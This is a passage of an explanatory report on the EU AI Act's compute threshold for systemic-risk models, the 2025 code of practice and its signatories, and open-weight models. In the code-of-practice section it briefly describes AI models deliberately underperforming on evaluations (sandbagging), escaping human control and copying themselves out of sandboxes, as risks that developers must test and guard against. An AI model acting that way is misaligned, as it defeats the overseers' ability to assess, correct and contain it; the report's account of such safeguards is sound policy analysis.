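The two developers trained on nearly the same amount of text, and DeepSeek's model takes up more disk space, yet its training took less than a tenth of the computing. At 37 billion active parameters, DeepSeek would have needed about 45 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, three times as many as it used. Regulators can therefore learn little from a model's size about whether it reaches the threshold.

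The amount of computing used to train a model is also an imperfect guide to its ability. In spring 2025 Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said that DeepSeek "has shown that frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, which quoted him, reported that DeepSeek's success had already started discussions inside the Commission about changing the threshold.

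The formula covers only pre-training, and DeepSeek later trained V3 further to make R1, its reasoning model. The Act would count that extra computing. But it would have had to be twice the computing used for V3's pre-training to bring the total to 10^25.

### Forecasts that the line would catch too many models

At the end of 2024 the Commission wrote that "a handful of companies" were developing models with systemic risk, but that this might change. Forecasts published the following spring suggested it would change quickly. One modelled how training computation would vary across new releases and projected that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 floating-point operations by the end of 2028.

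In a May 2025 report, Epoch AI projected how many notable models would exceed a threshold ten times higher, 10^26. It first projected each year's largest training run from investment, the price-performance of chips and the length of the run. It then extrapolated the number of notable models released each year and assumed that their computing use, relative to the largest model, would be distributed roughly as it had been since 2010. The median projection was about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030.

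For 2027, the cautious scenario gave about 10 models and the aggressive one about 80, and for 2030 the range was 61 to 528. But the number kept rising in every scenario, and the researchers concluded that regulators would have to cope with many models or raise their thresholds over time.

This follows from the median scenario's assumption that the computing used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year. At that rate, the largest run grows tenfold relative to a fixed threshold roughly every 18 months. Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 operations. Its estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations were 46 times the EU's threshold, six months before the duties applied.

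The Commission's "handful" was already out of date by then. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models with an estimated 10^25 operations or more, from a dozen developers including Huawei, Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch could not rule out another 22. The number of models the Act covers is probably somewhat different. It could be lower because the Act covers only models on the EU market, and one listed model, Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training. It could also be higher because the list omits variants of the same base model and any models that aren't publicly known.

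Two of the 33 models came from Mistral, the French company whose government had opposed the binding rules in 2023. Epoch AI's low-precision estimates are 1.1 × 10^25 operations for Mistral Large and 2.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large 2. If the estimates are right, Mistral passed the threshold in February 2024, before the Parliament voted on the final text. The two-tier system was supposed to leave most European developers with little more than paperwork, but Mistral, the best known of them, may have lost that protection before the Act was in force.

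A regulator can still manage thirty-three models from a dozen companies, especially since a company can use the same safety procedures for all its models. The stronger objection to the threshold is that the Act reserves the systemic-risk label for the most advanced models of the day, and a model trained with as much computing as the original GPT-4 no longer fits that description in 2026.

Growth in computing power has continued to put pressure on the threshold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026 show that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Companies use those chips to run models as well as train them, so this figure can't be converted directly into a number of new models.

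### Forecasts that it would miss capable ones

Philipp Hacker objected early on that the threshold was too high, and several technical developments that get around it in different ways have since strengthened his objection.

The simplest is more efficient training, and Epoch AI's checks of its own estimates help show how much it matters. When a developer had published too little, Epoch estimated a model's computing from its benchmark scores, and it tested this method on models whose computing it already knew. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold, but its training took 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model trained with more than four times its actual computing. The method erred in the other direction for Llama 3.1 405B, whose scores suggested a third less computing than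 Meta had used.

On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, and likely errors ranged up to a factor of 5. Training compute and capability are clearly correlated, but a threshold of 10^25 operations only roughly separates more capable models from less capable ones, because some models trained with 5 × 10^24 operations will be as capable as others trained with 2 × 10^25.

Developers can also stay below the threshold through distillation, in which a small model is trained on the output of a large one and gains much of its ability with a fraction of the computing. Recital 111 counts the computing used to generate the training data but does not mention the computing used to train the large model. Epoch AI thought that OpenAI's o1 and o3 were probably above 10^25 and that the small versions, o1-mini and o3-mini, were probably below it.

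Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its developer's software rewards successful attempts, counts towards the computing total because it happens before release and improves the model. But outsiders can't see how much computing it uses. The formula of 6 × parameters × tokens leaves it out, and Epoch AI gave no estimates for reasoning models such as o1 because their scores may not relate to their computing in the usual way.

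The threshold counts the computing used to train a model but not the computing used to run it. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, and it often does better with more computing for each answer. Two companies could therefore release equally capable products, one by using much more computing in training and the other by using much more for every reply, and only the first might cross the threshold. This matters more as companies run models as agents that work on a task for hours. The Commission can consider autonomy and tool use when it designates a model, but a company cannot tell from a number alone whether its model will be designated.

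### Why start with computing at all

The best argument for the threshold is that a company knows how much computing it will use to train a model before the model exists. Benchmarks can't be run until the model is finished, when the company may be days from releasing it. If the Commission learns of a large training run at the start, it and the company have time to prepare the evaluations that Article 55 requires.

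The amount of computing used to train a model is also hard to dispute, because a developer can add it up from its own records, while a benchmark score depends on which test the evaluators choose and how hard they try to bring out the model's abilities. A computing threshold also keeps the rules from applying to small developers, who are unlikely to cross it by accident because training a frontier model costs so much. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of its developer Anthropic, put the cost of training it at a few tens of millions of dollars. Universities and most start-ups cannot spend that much on one model.

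On this view the threshold is only a first filter. It can sometimes be wrong, because a provider can contest its model's classification and the Commission can designate a model that the threshold missed. This answers much of the criticism, provided that these corrections happen in practice. If the Commission never designates a model below the threshold, the threshold alone decides which models are covered, and its errors go uncorrected.

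The claim that computing is easy to measure holds only for the developer. Epoch AI rated its estimates as high-precision for nine of the 33 models on its list and as speculative for ten. The AI Office can get the true figures through notifications, and since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents. The public still depends on estimates, which is one reason the published list that Article 52 requires would be useful.

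### A higher line or a lower one

Governments mostly wanted a higher threshold. The regulatory news service MLex reported in July 2025 that France and Germany were pushing for one to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut the presumption that models above it pose systemic risk.

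It would be difficult to help European firms in this way without also exempting models that the negotiators had in mind in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2 and the original GPT-4 were both trained with 2.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations. Any threshold high enough to exempt the French model would therefore also exempt GPT-4, along with Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both at 1.6 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^26, which the Spanish presidency proposed in November 2023, would have covered only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 among the 25 models for which Epoch AI gave a figure.

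To cover DeepSeek-V3 by its pre-training compute alone, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to about 3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, which would also cover many models that nobody considers to be at the frontier. In spring 2025, lawyers at Pinsent Masons wrote that raising the threshold would fit the EU's drive to reduce regulatory burdens, and that lowering it would acknowledge what DeepSeek had achieved.

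A threshold that adjusted automatically would avoid some of these problems. The Commission could, for example, presume systemic risk in any model trained with more than a tenth of the computing used in the largest training run to date. In Epoch AI's median scenario, about 11 notable models a year would exceed that threshold by 2030, compared with a cumulative total of 235 above a fixed threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations. A relative threshold would also match the Act's idea of the most advanced models at a given time.

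It would also require a company to know how much computing its competitors had used, which they keep secret. And a model would leave the class when someone else trained a larger one, even though it was as dangerous as before. Whether that is acceptable depends on how far one believes the Commission's point about society adapting. Last year's models matter less if hospitals and banks have strengthened their defences against what those models can do, but otherwise the risk remains.

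### What happened to the number

In March 2025 the Commission said that the AI Office would clarify how it classifies models with systemic risk, with help from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service. That spring Regnier acknowledged both complaints, that many models were probably above the threshold and that DeepSeek had matched the leading models while staying below it. He said the threshold should be adjusted over time.

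In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would use the European AI Board meeting on 18 September to tell member states about its plan to update the threshold. The Commission preferred to make this change on its own, by delegated act, rather than as part of the wider reform of the EU's digital rules.

Nine months later, the Commission had still not updated the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged a change but that the Commission had not committed to one, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. The Joint Research Centre has published six reports on classifying models and evaluating their risks, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*. The Digital Omnibus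 then amended the Act in July 2026 without changing the threshold. In late November 2026, the Commission's online copy of Article 51 still listed it as 10^25.

The Commission has had reasons to hesitate over changing the threshold. Companies had planned their compliance around 10^25, and a change shortly before enforcement began in August 2026 would have shifted the obligations of firms already in talks with the AI Office. Bertuzzi described the issue as a test of whether the EU could combine adaptability with legal predictability, and the Commission has so far favored predictability. But Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and a Commission spokesperson had described two ways in which it no longer did.

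Designation is meant to cover capable models below the threshold, but the Commission also does not appear to have designated any by December 2026. Pinsent Masons thought it "highly likely" in 2025 that the Commission would consider an app like DeepSeek for designation, whether or not its model met the threshold. The Commission may have done so, since it does not have to announce which models it is considering. It does not appear to have published the list of models with systemic risk either.

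It is also unclear how many companies the European Commission treats as covered. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its note on what would change in August 2026, mentions that most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice but gives no figure.

The forecast that the threshold would miss capable models came true early. DeepSeek released V3, which fell below the threshold, in December 2024, seven months before the duties applied. The forecast that the threshold would catch too many models has come true in a weaker form. By mid-2025 it covered models from more than a handful of companies, but the estimate of 103 to 306 models is for the end of 2028 and is still open. Epoch AI's projection of about 30 models above 10^26 floating-point operations by the start of 2027 is also open, because too few developers disclose how much computing they use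 for anyone to check it quickly.

The broader claim that the threshold would soon be obsolete partly held. A threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations was out of date as a description of the most advanced models before the AI Office could enforce the rules. It still works as a legal trigger, because any company that trains a model at that scale has to report it and carry out the duties in Article 55, and the largest models are far above the threshold.

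## The 2025 code of practice and the companies that refused it

The code of practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies the detail that Article 55 leaves out. Some people had expected company pressure to leave the code with little substance. Others had expected it to demand more than the law does, causing major developers to refuse to sign.

### Who wrote it

A developer that signs the code can show the AI Office that it follows it, instead of building its own case for compliance. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the official text of the safety chapter, states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

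The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting, which began in July 2024. More than 1,400 people from industry, universities, civil society, rights holders and national governments took part, according to the European Commission. The three rounds of consultation included over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani led the work on transparency. Matthias Samwald (risk assessment), Yoshua Bengio (technical safeguards) and Marietje Schaake (governance) led three other groups, which dealt with the most capable models.

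In 2023 Luciano Floridi and other academics objected that codes written by companies reward those that invest least in them. The 2025 code partly met that objection because independent experts were in charge of it and companies could only comment on the text. Companies still had leverage, because the code was voluntary and would have achieved little if the main developers had refused to sign it.

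### How the drafts changed

The second draft contained commitments, measures for carrying them out, and performance indicators for judging the result. Participants could comment on it until 15 January 2025. The chairs acknowledged in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had mainly refined these elements and had not yet made the parts fit together.

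The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) followed in March. It dropped the performance indicators and had two commitments for all developers and sixteen more for those with systemic-risk models. The final text has only ten commitments on safety and security. The Commission had planned to release it on 2 May, according to Jackson's *Europe’s General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (2025), but it came out late, 23 days before the duties began to apply.

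One commitment can cover several duties, so going from sixteen commitments to ten does not by itself make the code weaker. The third commitment in the final text, for example, covers model evaluations, risk modelling, risk estimates and monitoring after release. The loss of the indicators matters more, because outsiders could have measured companies against them. The final text relies heavily on the word "appropriate", which its glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk.

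At least one large developer, Google, thought the text had moved toward its position. It wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals "than where it began".

### Warnings from both sides

CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that the co-chairs of the European Parliament's working group welcomed the final code and urged the Commission, governments and others involved to resist efforts to weaken it. They also said its effect would depend on whether the AI Office could monitor companies and act against them.

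Large technology companies and the chief executives of European firms criticised the drafting process and wanted more time to comply (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). When Meta announced on 18 July that it would not sign, its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" and forecast that it would "throttle" the development and release of frontier models in Europe.

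Nobody knew in mid-July how many companies would join Meta in refusing to sign. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* treated both the code's official endorsement and its signatories as undecided. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, urged all developers to sign it.

### The transparency and copyright chapters

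Two of the code's three chapters are for every developer of general-purpose models. The transparency chapter has three measures. Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* links them to the first two duties in Article 53, which are to provide documentation for the authorities and information for companies that build on the model. Developers can record all of this in one standard form. The chapter does not apply to open models that are exempt from those duties.

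The copyright chapter does apply to open models. A signatory has to write a copyright policy, keep it up to date and make someone responsible for it. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* summarises the other measures:

- collect only lawfully accessible material when crawling the web;
- obey robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone, and similar signals;
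- stay away from sites known for copyright infringement;
- take technical steps to reduce infringing output, and forbid infringing use in the terms of service;
- give rights holders a contact point and handle their complaints fairly.

Following these measures does not protect a company from a copyright lawsuit. The commitment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, concerns only the duty to have a copyright policy and does not change EU copyright law. The code does not cover the public summary of training content.

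### The safety and security chapter

The third chapter applies to developers of models with systemic risk. In a statement published with the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, its chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations. They repeatedly told the AI Office this, and shared the worry that the computing threshold would soon cover too many models. Companies with few staff could then face rules the drafters had designed for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

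A signatory first writes a safety and security framework that sets out how it assesses risks, when it tests and what safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. The framework must also say when the company expects to reach the next level of risk. The company must finalise the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It must then review the framework at least once a year to check whether it is still adequate and whether the company has kept to it.

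**Identifying risks.** Four risks are compulsory for every signatory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as a model that makes it much easier for someone to build a weapon;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

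A company that signs the code also has to look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The code gives examples to consider, including discrimination, loss of privacy, child sexual abuse material and the concentration of power. A company may conclude that such a risk is not systemic for its model, but it cannot drop any of the four risks that the code requires every signatory to assess.

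**Evaluation.** The company then tests the model for each risk it has identified. The tests must be reproducible and try to bring out everything the model can do, including by changing its tools or training it further. Testers should match the skill and effort of the people who might misuse the model. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Under the code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations.

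The company sets criteria in advance for how much risk it will accept. For the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its current model has not reached. It must add a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again. It may have to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model.

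The code includes a stopping point that Article 55 lacks, but each company decides where that point is. Two signatories could test equally capable models, reach opposite decisions, and both comply with the code if they had justified their criteria.

Evaluators who do not depend on the company financially or managerially must also test the model. The company can skip this if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which requires that it score no higher on benchmarks and have no new way to do harm. The company can also skip outside testing if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its decision.

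After release, the company must give independent researchers free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. A researcher who finds a dangerous ability can therefore publish the finding even if the company objects.

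A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so the code requires developers to defend unreleased weights against insiders and outside attackers. It describes the outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. Hostile governments can spend far more, but a company has to plan for them only if it counts them among its "expected threat actors".

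The security measures include encrypting the model weights, keeping a register of every device that stores them, checking every six months who has access, and running models in sandboxes so that they cannot copy themselves out. A model is exempt if a more capable one can be downloaded, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

Under the code, a company sends the AI Office a report on each model before release, with its test results, its reasons for accepting the remaining risk and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a short interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. It has to update the report on its most capable models at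 least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a better model is about to replace them.

A company has to publish only a summary of its framework and reports, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can leave commercially sensitive information out of the summary.

Under the code, someone in senior management must monitor the risks and may not also run research or product development. A board committee or similar body oversees the process. One sign of a healthy risk culture, according to the code, is that the company doesn't punish employees who take information about systemic risks to the authorities.

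A signatory must also report serious incidents that directly or indirectly involve its model. The deadline runs from the day the company learns of the model's involvement.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
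| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

The reporting deadlines seem to be shorter for incidents whose damage can spread faster, since companies have longer to report a death than a stolen model. They must send updates every four weeks until an incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that.

### Too weak or beyond the law?

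The final text partly supports the industry's complaint. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the Act's list of serious incidents. It also covers board committees, free access for outside researchers and a limit on delaying their publications, none of which appear in Article 55.

The Commission answers that the code imposes no obligations because it is voluntary guidance on duties that already exist. That is formally correct, but the charge that the code goes beyond the law is stronger if the AI Office treats the code as the minimum for every company, including those that refused it. No court had ruled on this by December 2026, so the forecast that the code would go beyond the law is still open.

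The warning that company pressure would strip the code of substance was partly right. The drafters removed the performance indicators, and the final text lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable and publish very little. But it kept the demanding parts, including outside testing, unredacted reports to a regulator and a duty to hold back unsafe models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

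### Who signed

Companies began signing the code after the Commission invited them to on 17 July 2025. Google announced on 30 July that it would sign, though it remained concerned that the Act and the code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. It estimated that rapid adoption of AI could add 8 per cent, or €1.4 trillion, a year to Europe's economy by 2034.

On 1 August the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed the code as an adequate way to show compliance. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 26 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the European developers at the centre of the 2023 dispute, had both signed.

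The list later grew and then shrank.

| Commission's list | Full signatories | Added since the previous list | Gone since the previous list |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 26 | | |
| April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA, re-inventa | Re-AuditIA |
| September 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa, Virtuo Turing |

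The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives no reason for the departures. A signatory may withdraw at any time, but the page doesn't show whether these eight withdrew or the Commission removed them. They may not have needed the code, since companies that only planned to develop a general-purpose model could sign, and a small firm that builds products on another company's model usually has no duties under Chapter V. None of the eight was a major model developer, and every large company that signed in August 2025 was still on the list a year later.

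### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Meta is the only large American developer that publicly rejected the whole code. Besides overreach, Kaplan complained of legal uncertainty for model developers.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes the company's statement that it supported AI safety but found other parts of the Act and code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. This is close to the reverse of what one might expect from the industry's general complaint. xAI accepted the longest and most demanding chapter and refused the two short ones.

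One possible reason is that large developers already did some of what the safety chapter requires. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the measures in the third draft with leading companies' existing commitments and voluntary practices. A company with its own safety framework has less to add, so complying should cost it less. Copyright rules, by contrast, can affect which data a company may use for training at all.

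None of the lists includes a large Chinese developer such as DeepSeek, Alibaba or Huawei, though Epoch AI thought in 2025 that Huawei had trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission does not explain their absence, which does not show that they made a reasoned refusal like Meta's. Still, for any Chinese model on the EU market, the AI Office has no commitments from the developer to check.

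Nvidia is also missing, although it too was on Epoch AI's list. In September 2026 it joined Meta, xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in signing the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. That pledge includes independent audits and internal controls, so Meta evidently did not object in principle to promising outside checks. But the American pledge is self-regulation, while the EU code supplements a law with fines.

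The forecast that major firms would not sign the code was partly right. Meta refused, xAI declined to sign two chapters, and some important developers never appeared on the list of signatories. But most of the companies with the best-known frontier models signed the whole code.

### What refusing changes

A company that refuses the code still has to prove that it meets the Act's duties. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says it expects such a company to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the code.

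A company that refuses to sign the code may receive more requests for information and for access to its models throughout their life, because the AI Office knows less about how the company works. A company that opts out of some chapters loses the benefits of signing only for those chapters. xAI opted out of the transparency and copyright chapters, so it has to show by other means that it meets its duties in those areas.

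The AI Office promised that during the first year, until August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* described this as a possible "safe harbour". No company could be fined during that year anyway, so the promise mainly spared signatories a dispute over whether they were already breaking the law.

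The lasting advantages of signing are more predictable supervision and perhaps smaller penalties. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and lower fines. Even a modest reduction would be worth having, because the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion.

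This difference in treatment is the basis for the US government's accusation, which Bertuzzi also reported, that the Commission was forcing American companies to sign. Companies did face pressure, but Meta's refusal is the best evidence that they were not forced, since a company could decline and keep operating under the same law.

The Commission has promised to review the code at least every two years, so by July 2027, and it will invite signatories to sign any new version. Some could leave if the AI Office makes the text stricter, so the drafters will again have to weigh stricter rules against keeping companies signed up.

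### Whether signatories keep their word

No independent body appears to have published an audit of whether signatories keep their commitments. The comparison by Stelling and colleagues came out the day after the final code but looked at a draft, so it cannot show whether anyone complied. In July 2026, shortly before fines became possible, OpenAI published its own account of how its safety, security and transparency work matches the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). This account is useful as a list of claims to check.

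Signatories also meet in a task force that the AI Office chairs. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* that the task force first met in January 2026 to coordinate guidance, technical developments and research. Its fourth meeting, on 17 July, covered the safety and copyright chapters. The task force helps companies interpret the code in the same way, but its members are the companies an auditor would need to examine.

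The meaning of some commitments was still unsettled more than a year after the code was published. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how companies should read the commitment on internal responsibility. It gives them priorities and a detailed checklist, drawing on practice in other safety-critical industries. Auditors could also use the checklist, though the report does not assess any company.

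In November 2026 the Future Society, other organisations and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what companies report, such as their computing use and evaluation results. They argued that the most demanding obligations depend on the providers' own declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By then the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about safety incidents, but the companies also supply the answers to such requests.

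Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that checking test results would not be enough, because companies also choose what counts as "safe", which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The code already does part of this by requiring signatories to record their key decisions and show the record to the AI Office on request. For now, outsiders can see a company's choices only where it decides to publish them.

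## Warnings that the Act would cripple open models

The security rules in the code of practice are designed for developers that want to keep their models' weights secret, but some developers publish theirs. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own computers and change it without the developer's permission or knowledge. Researchers use these open-weight models because they can study their internal workings. Companies and public bodies use them because they can adapt a model without sending private data to its developer.

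From 2023 on, people who build or release open models warned that the Act would cripple this work in Europe. They made three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

1. Volunteers and academics would face duties that they could not meet.
2. Companies would withhold open models from Europe.
3. European developers of open models would fall behind the rest of the world.

### The letters of 2023 and 2024

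In an April 2023 letter published by Open Future, a think tank that promotes open access to knowledge, eight organisations asked for a clearer exemption for open-source AI. They included Wikimedia and two of the main websites where developers share code and models, GitHub and Hugging Face. The signatories accepted requirements for commercial and high-risk systems but wanted non-commercial development to stay free of them. In May, Open Future pointed out that neither the Commission's 2021 proposal nor the Council's 2022 position treated open-source AI as a separate category.

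LAION, a non-profit organisation that publishes data sets and models, warned in *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* of 28 April 2023 that rules treating all foundation models as high-risk could make it "difficult or impossible" to develop open-source ones in Europe. It also feared that Europe would come to depend on a few foreign companies and might pass a "point-of-no-return". The letter's supporters included the German AI Association (which has more than 400 member companies), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, and Robin Rombach, who helped develop the image generator Stable Diffusion.

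LAION's warning applied only if the Act treated every foundation model as high-risk. In June 2023 the Parliament instead gave these models their own list of duties. According to Open Future, those duties prompted the most detailed of the warnings, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, which GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, LAION and Open Future published on 26 July. GitHub wrote in a post about the paper, *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, that the Act "risks chilling open source AI development". In the press, Morrison (2023) went further, reporting in *Will the EU AI Act be the death of open source* that compulsory outside audits could make open-source development unrealistic.

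The most prominent critics were Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, and Daniel Ek, chief executive of Spotify. They argued that regulating "theoretical harms" in advance would stifle innovation in *Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek on Why Europe Should Embrace Open-Source AI*, which The Economist published on 21 August 2024, three weeks after the Act came into force. They also said regulatory uncertainty would prevent Meta from releasing models such as its multimodal Llama, which can understand images, so European organisations would miss the latest open-source technology.

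The 2023 warnings were about drafts of the AI Act. Zuckerberg and Ek did not name the Act. Their detailed example was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, under which regulators had told Meta to delay training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts.

### What the exemption covers

Under Article 53(2), developers of open models without systemic risk have only two of the four basic duties, which are to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with systemic risk must meet all the duties in Articles 53 and 55, whatever the licence.

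The Act does not define "open source", and Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) notes that this leaves the Commission some room for interpretation. Article 53(2) sets conditions for the licence, so a model can have public weights and still not qualify for the open-source exemption.

In August 2026 Meta published Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, modify and pass on the model. That licence clearly fits Article 53(2). In October Meta published the much larger Muse Spark Open under its own licence, which may not fit. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, which implies that some cannot use it for free.

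### Duties that volunteers could not meet

The six organisations examined the Parliament's draft article by article. They wrote that a group such as EleutherAI, which was run by volunteers for almost three years without being a legal entity, could not carry out several of the duties in the draft.

| Duty in the Parliament's draft | Why volunteers could not meet it | Adopted Act, for an open model without systemic risk |
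|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | It needs a finished product and staff who know the law | No such duty |
| Evaluation with independent experts | It could mean paying outside auditors | No duty to evaluate |
| Measuring energy use | Only the owner of the computers has the figures | No duty to measure it |
| Keeping documentation for ten years | A loose group has nobody to make responsible | Exempt from the documentation itself |

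These were practical objections, and the one about energy came from experience. EleutherAI said its cloud providers considered some of the figures the Parliament wanted proprietary and did not share them.

The organisations proposed baseline requirements on transparency, data governance, documentation and risk assessment for every foundation model on the market, rather than a blanket exemption. The remaining duties would apply only to models that were commercially deployed or above a threshold that the AI Office would set and review. They also asked that publishing a component in a public repository should not by itself subject its developers to the Act.

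The adopted law has a similar structure, with basic duties for all and further duties above a threshold. For ordinary open models, it is lighter than the proposal in not requiring risk assessment or data governance, but heavier in requiring a copyright policy, which the Parliament's article on foundation models did not contain. The resemblance doesn't prove that the paper caused the change, because the Spanish presidency and the three governments that opposed binding rules also wanted lighter duties for small developers.

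A competent volunteer project should be able to write the summary of training content. EleutherAI had already documented The Pile, its 800-gigabyte training data set, and the paper argued that open projects need good documentation to attract contributors. Large companies have also met only a modest standard so far. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the first Muse Spark, uses a template that requires only a range for the amount of training data. The Irish research group AI Accountability Lab rated the document in July 2026, giving it 72 out of 100 for transparency and 48 for usefulness (*Muse Spark*, 2026).

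The copyright policy may be harder, particularly for groups that train on data sets other people collected. Some legal scholars still think the adopted text discourages people from maintaining open projects in Europe, and nobody seems to have counted the projects that volunteers gave up or never started. But the duties that the six organisations called impossible do not apply to the models they were worried about. The claim about volunteers failed as a forecast about the law, probably in part because the people who made it persuaded lawmakers to change the draft.

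### After the weights are public

For the most capable models, publishing the weights makes some of the Act's duties very hard to perform. Under Article 55 and the code of practice, a developer's safety work continues throughout the model's life. A company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a customer, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model, but once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this to the copies that other people hold.

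Anyone with a copy can also train the safeguards away without telling the developer. The duty to report serious incidents has a similar problem, because the code's deadlines start when a company learns that its model was involved, and the developer of a downloaded model may never find out.

The six organisations therefore thought that responsibility should move to whoever puts the model to use. They pointed to ordinary open-source software, where a manufacturer that builds a free component into a product has to make sure the product complies, and the volunteers who wrote the component have no obligations to the manufacturer. This is a good argument for a hiring tool or customer-service chatbot, because the firm selling it can test and fix it. It works badly when the danger comes from the user, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack will not assess the risks first.

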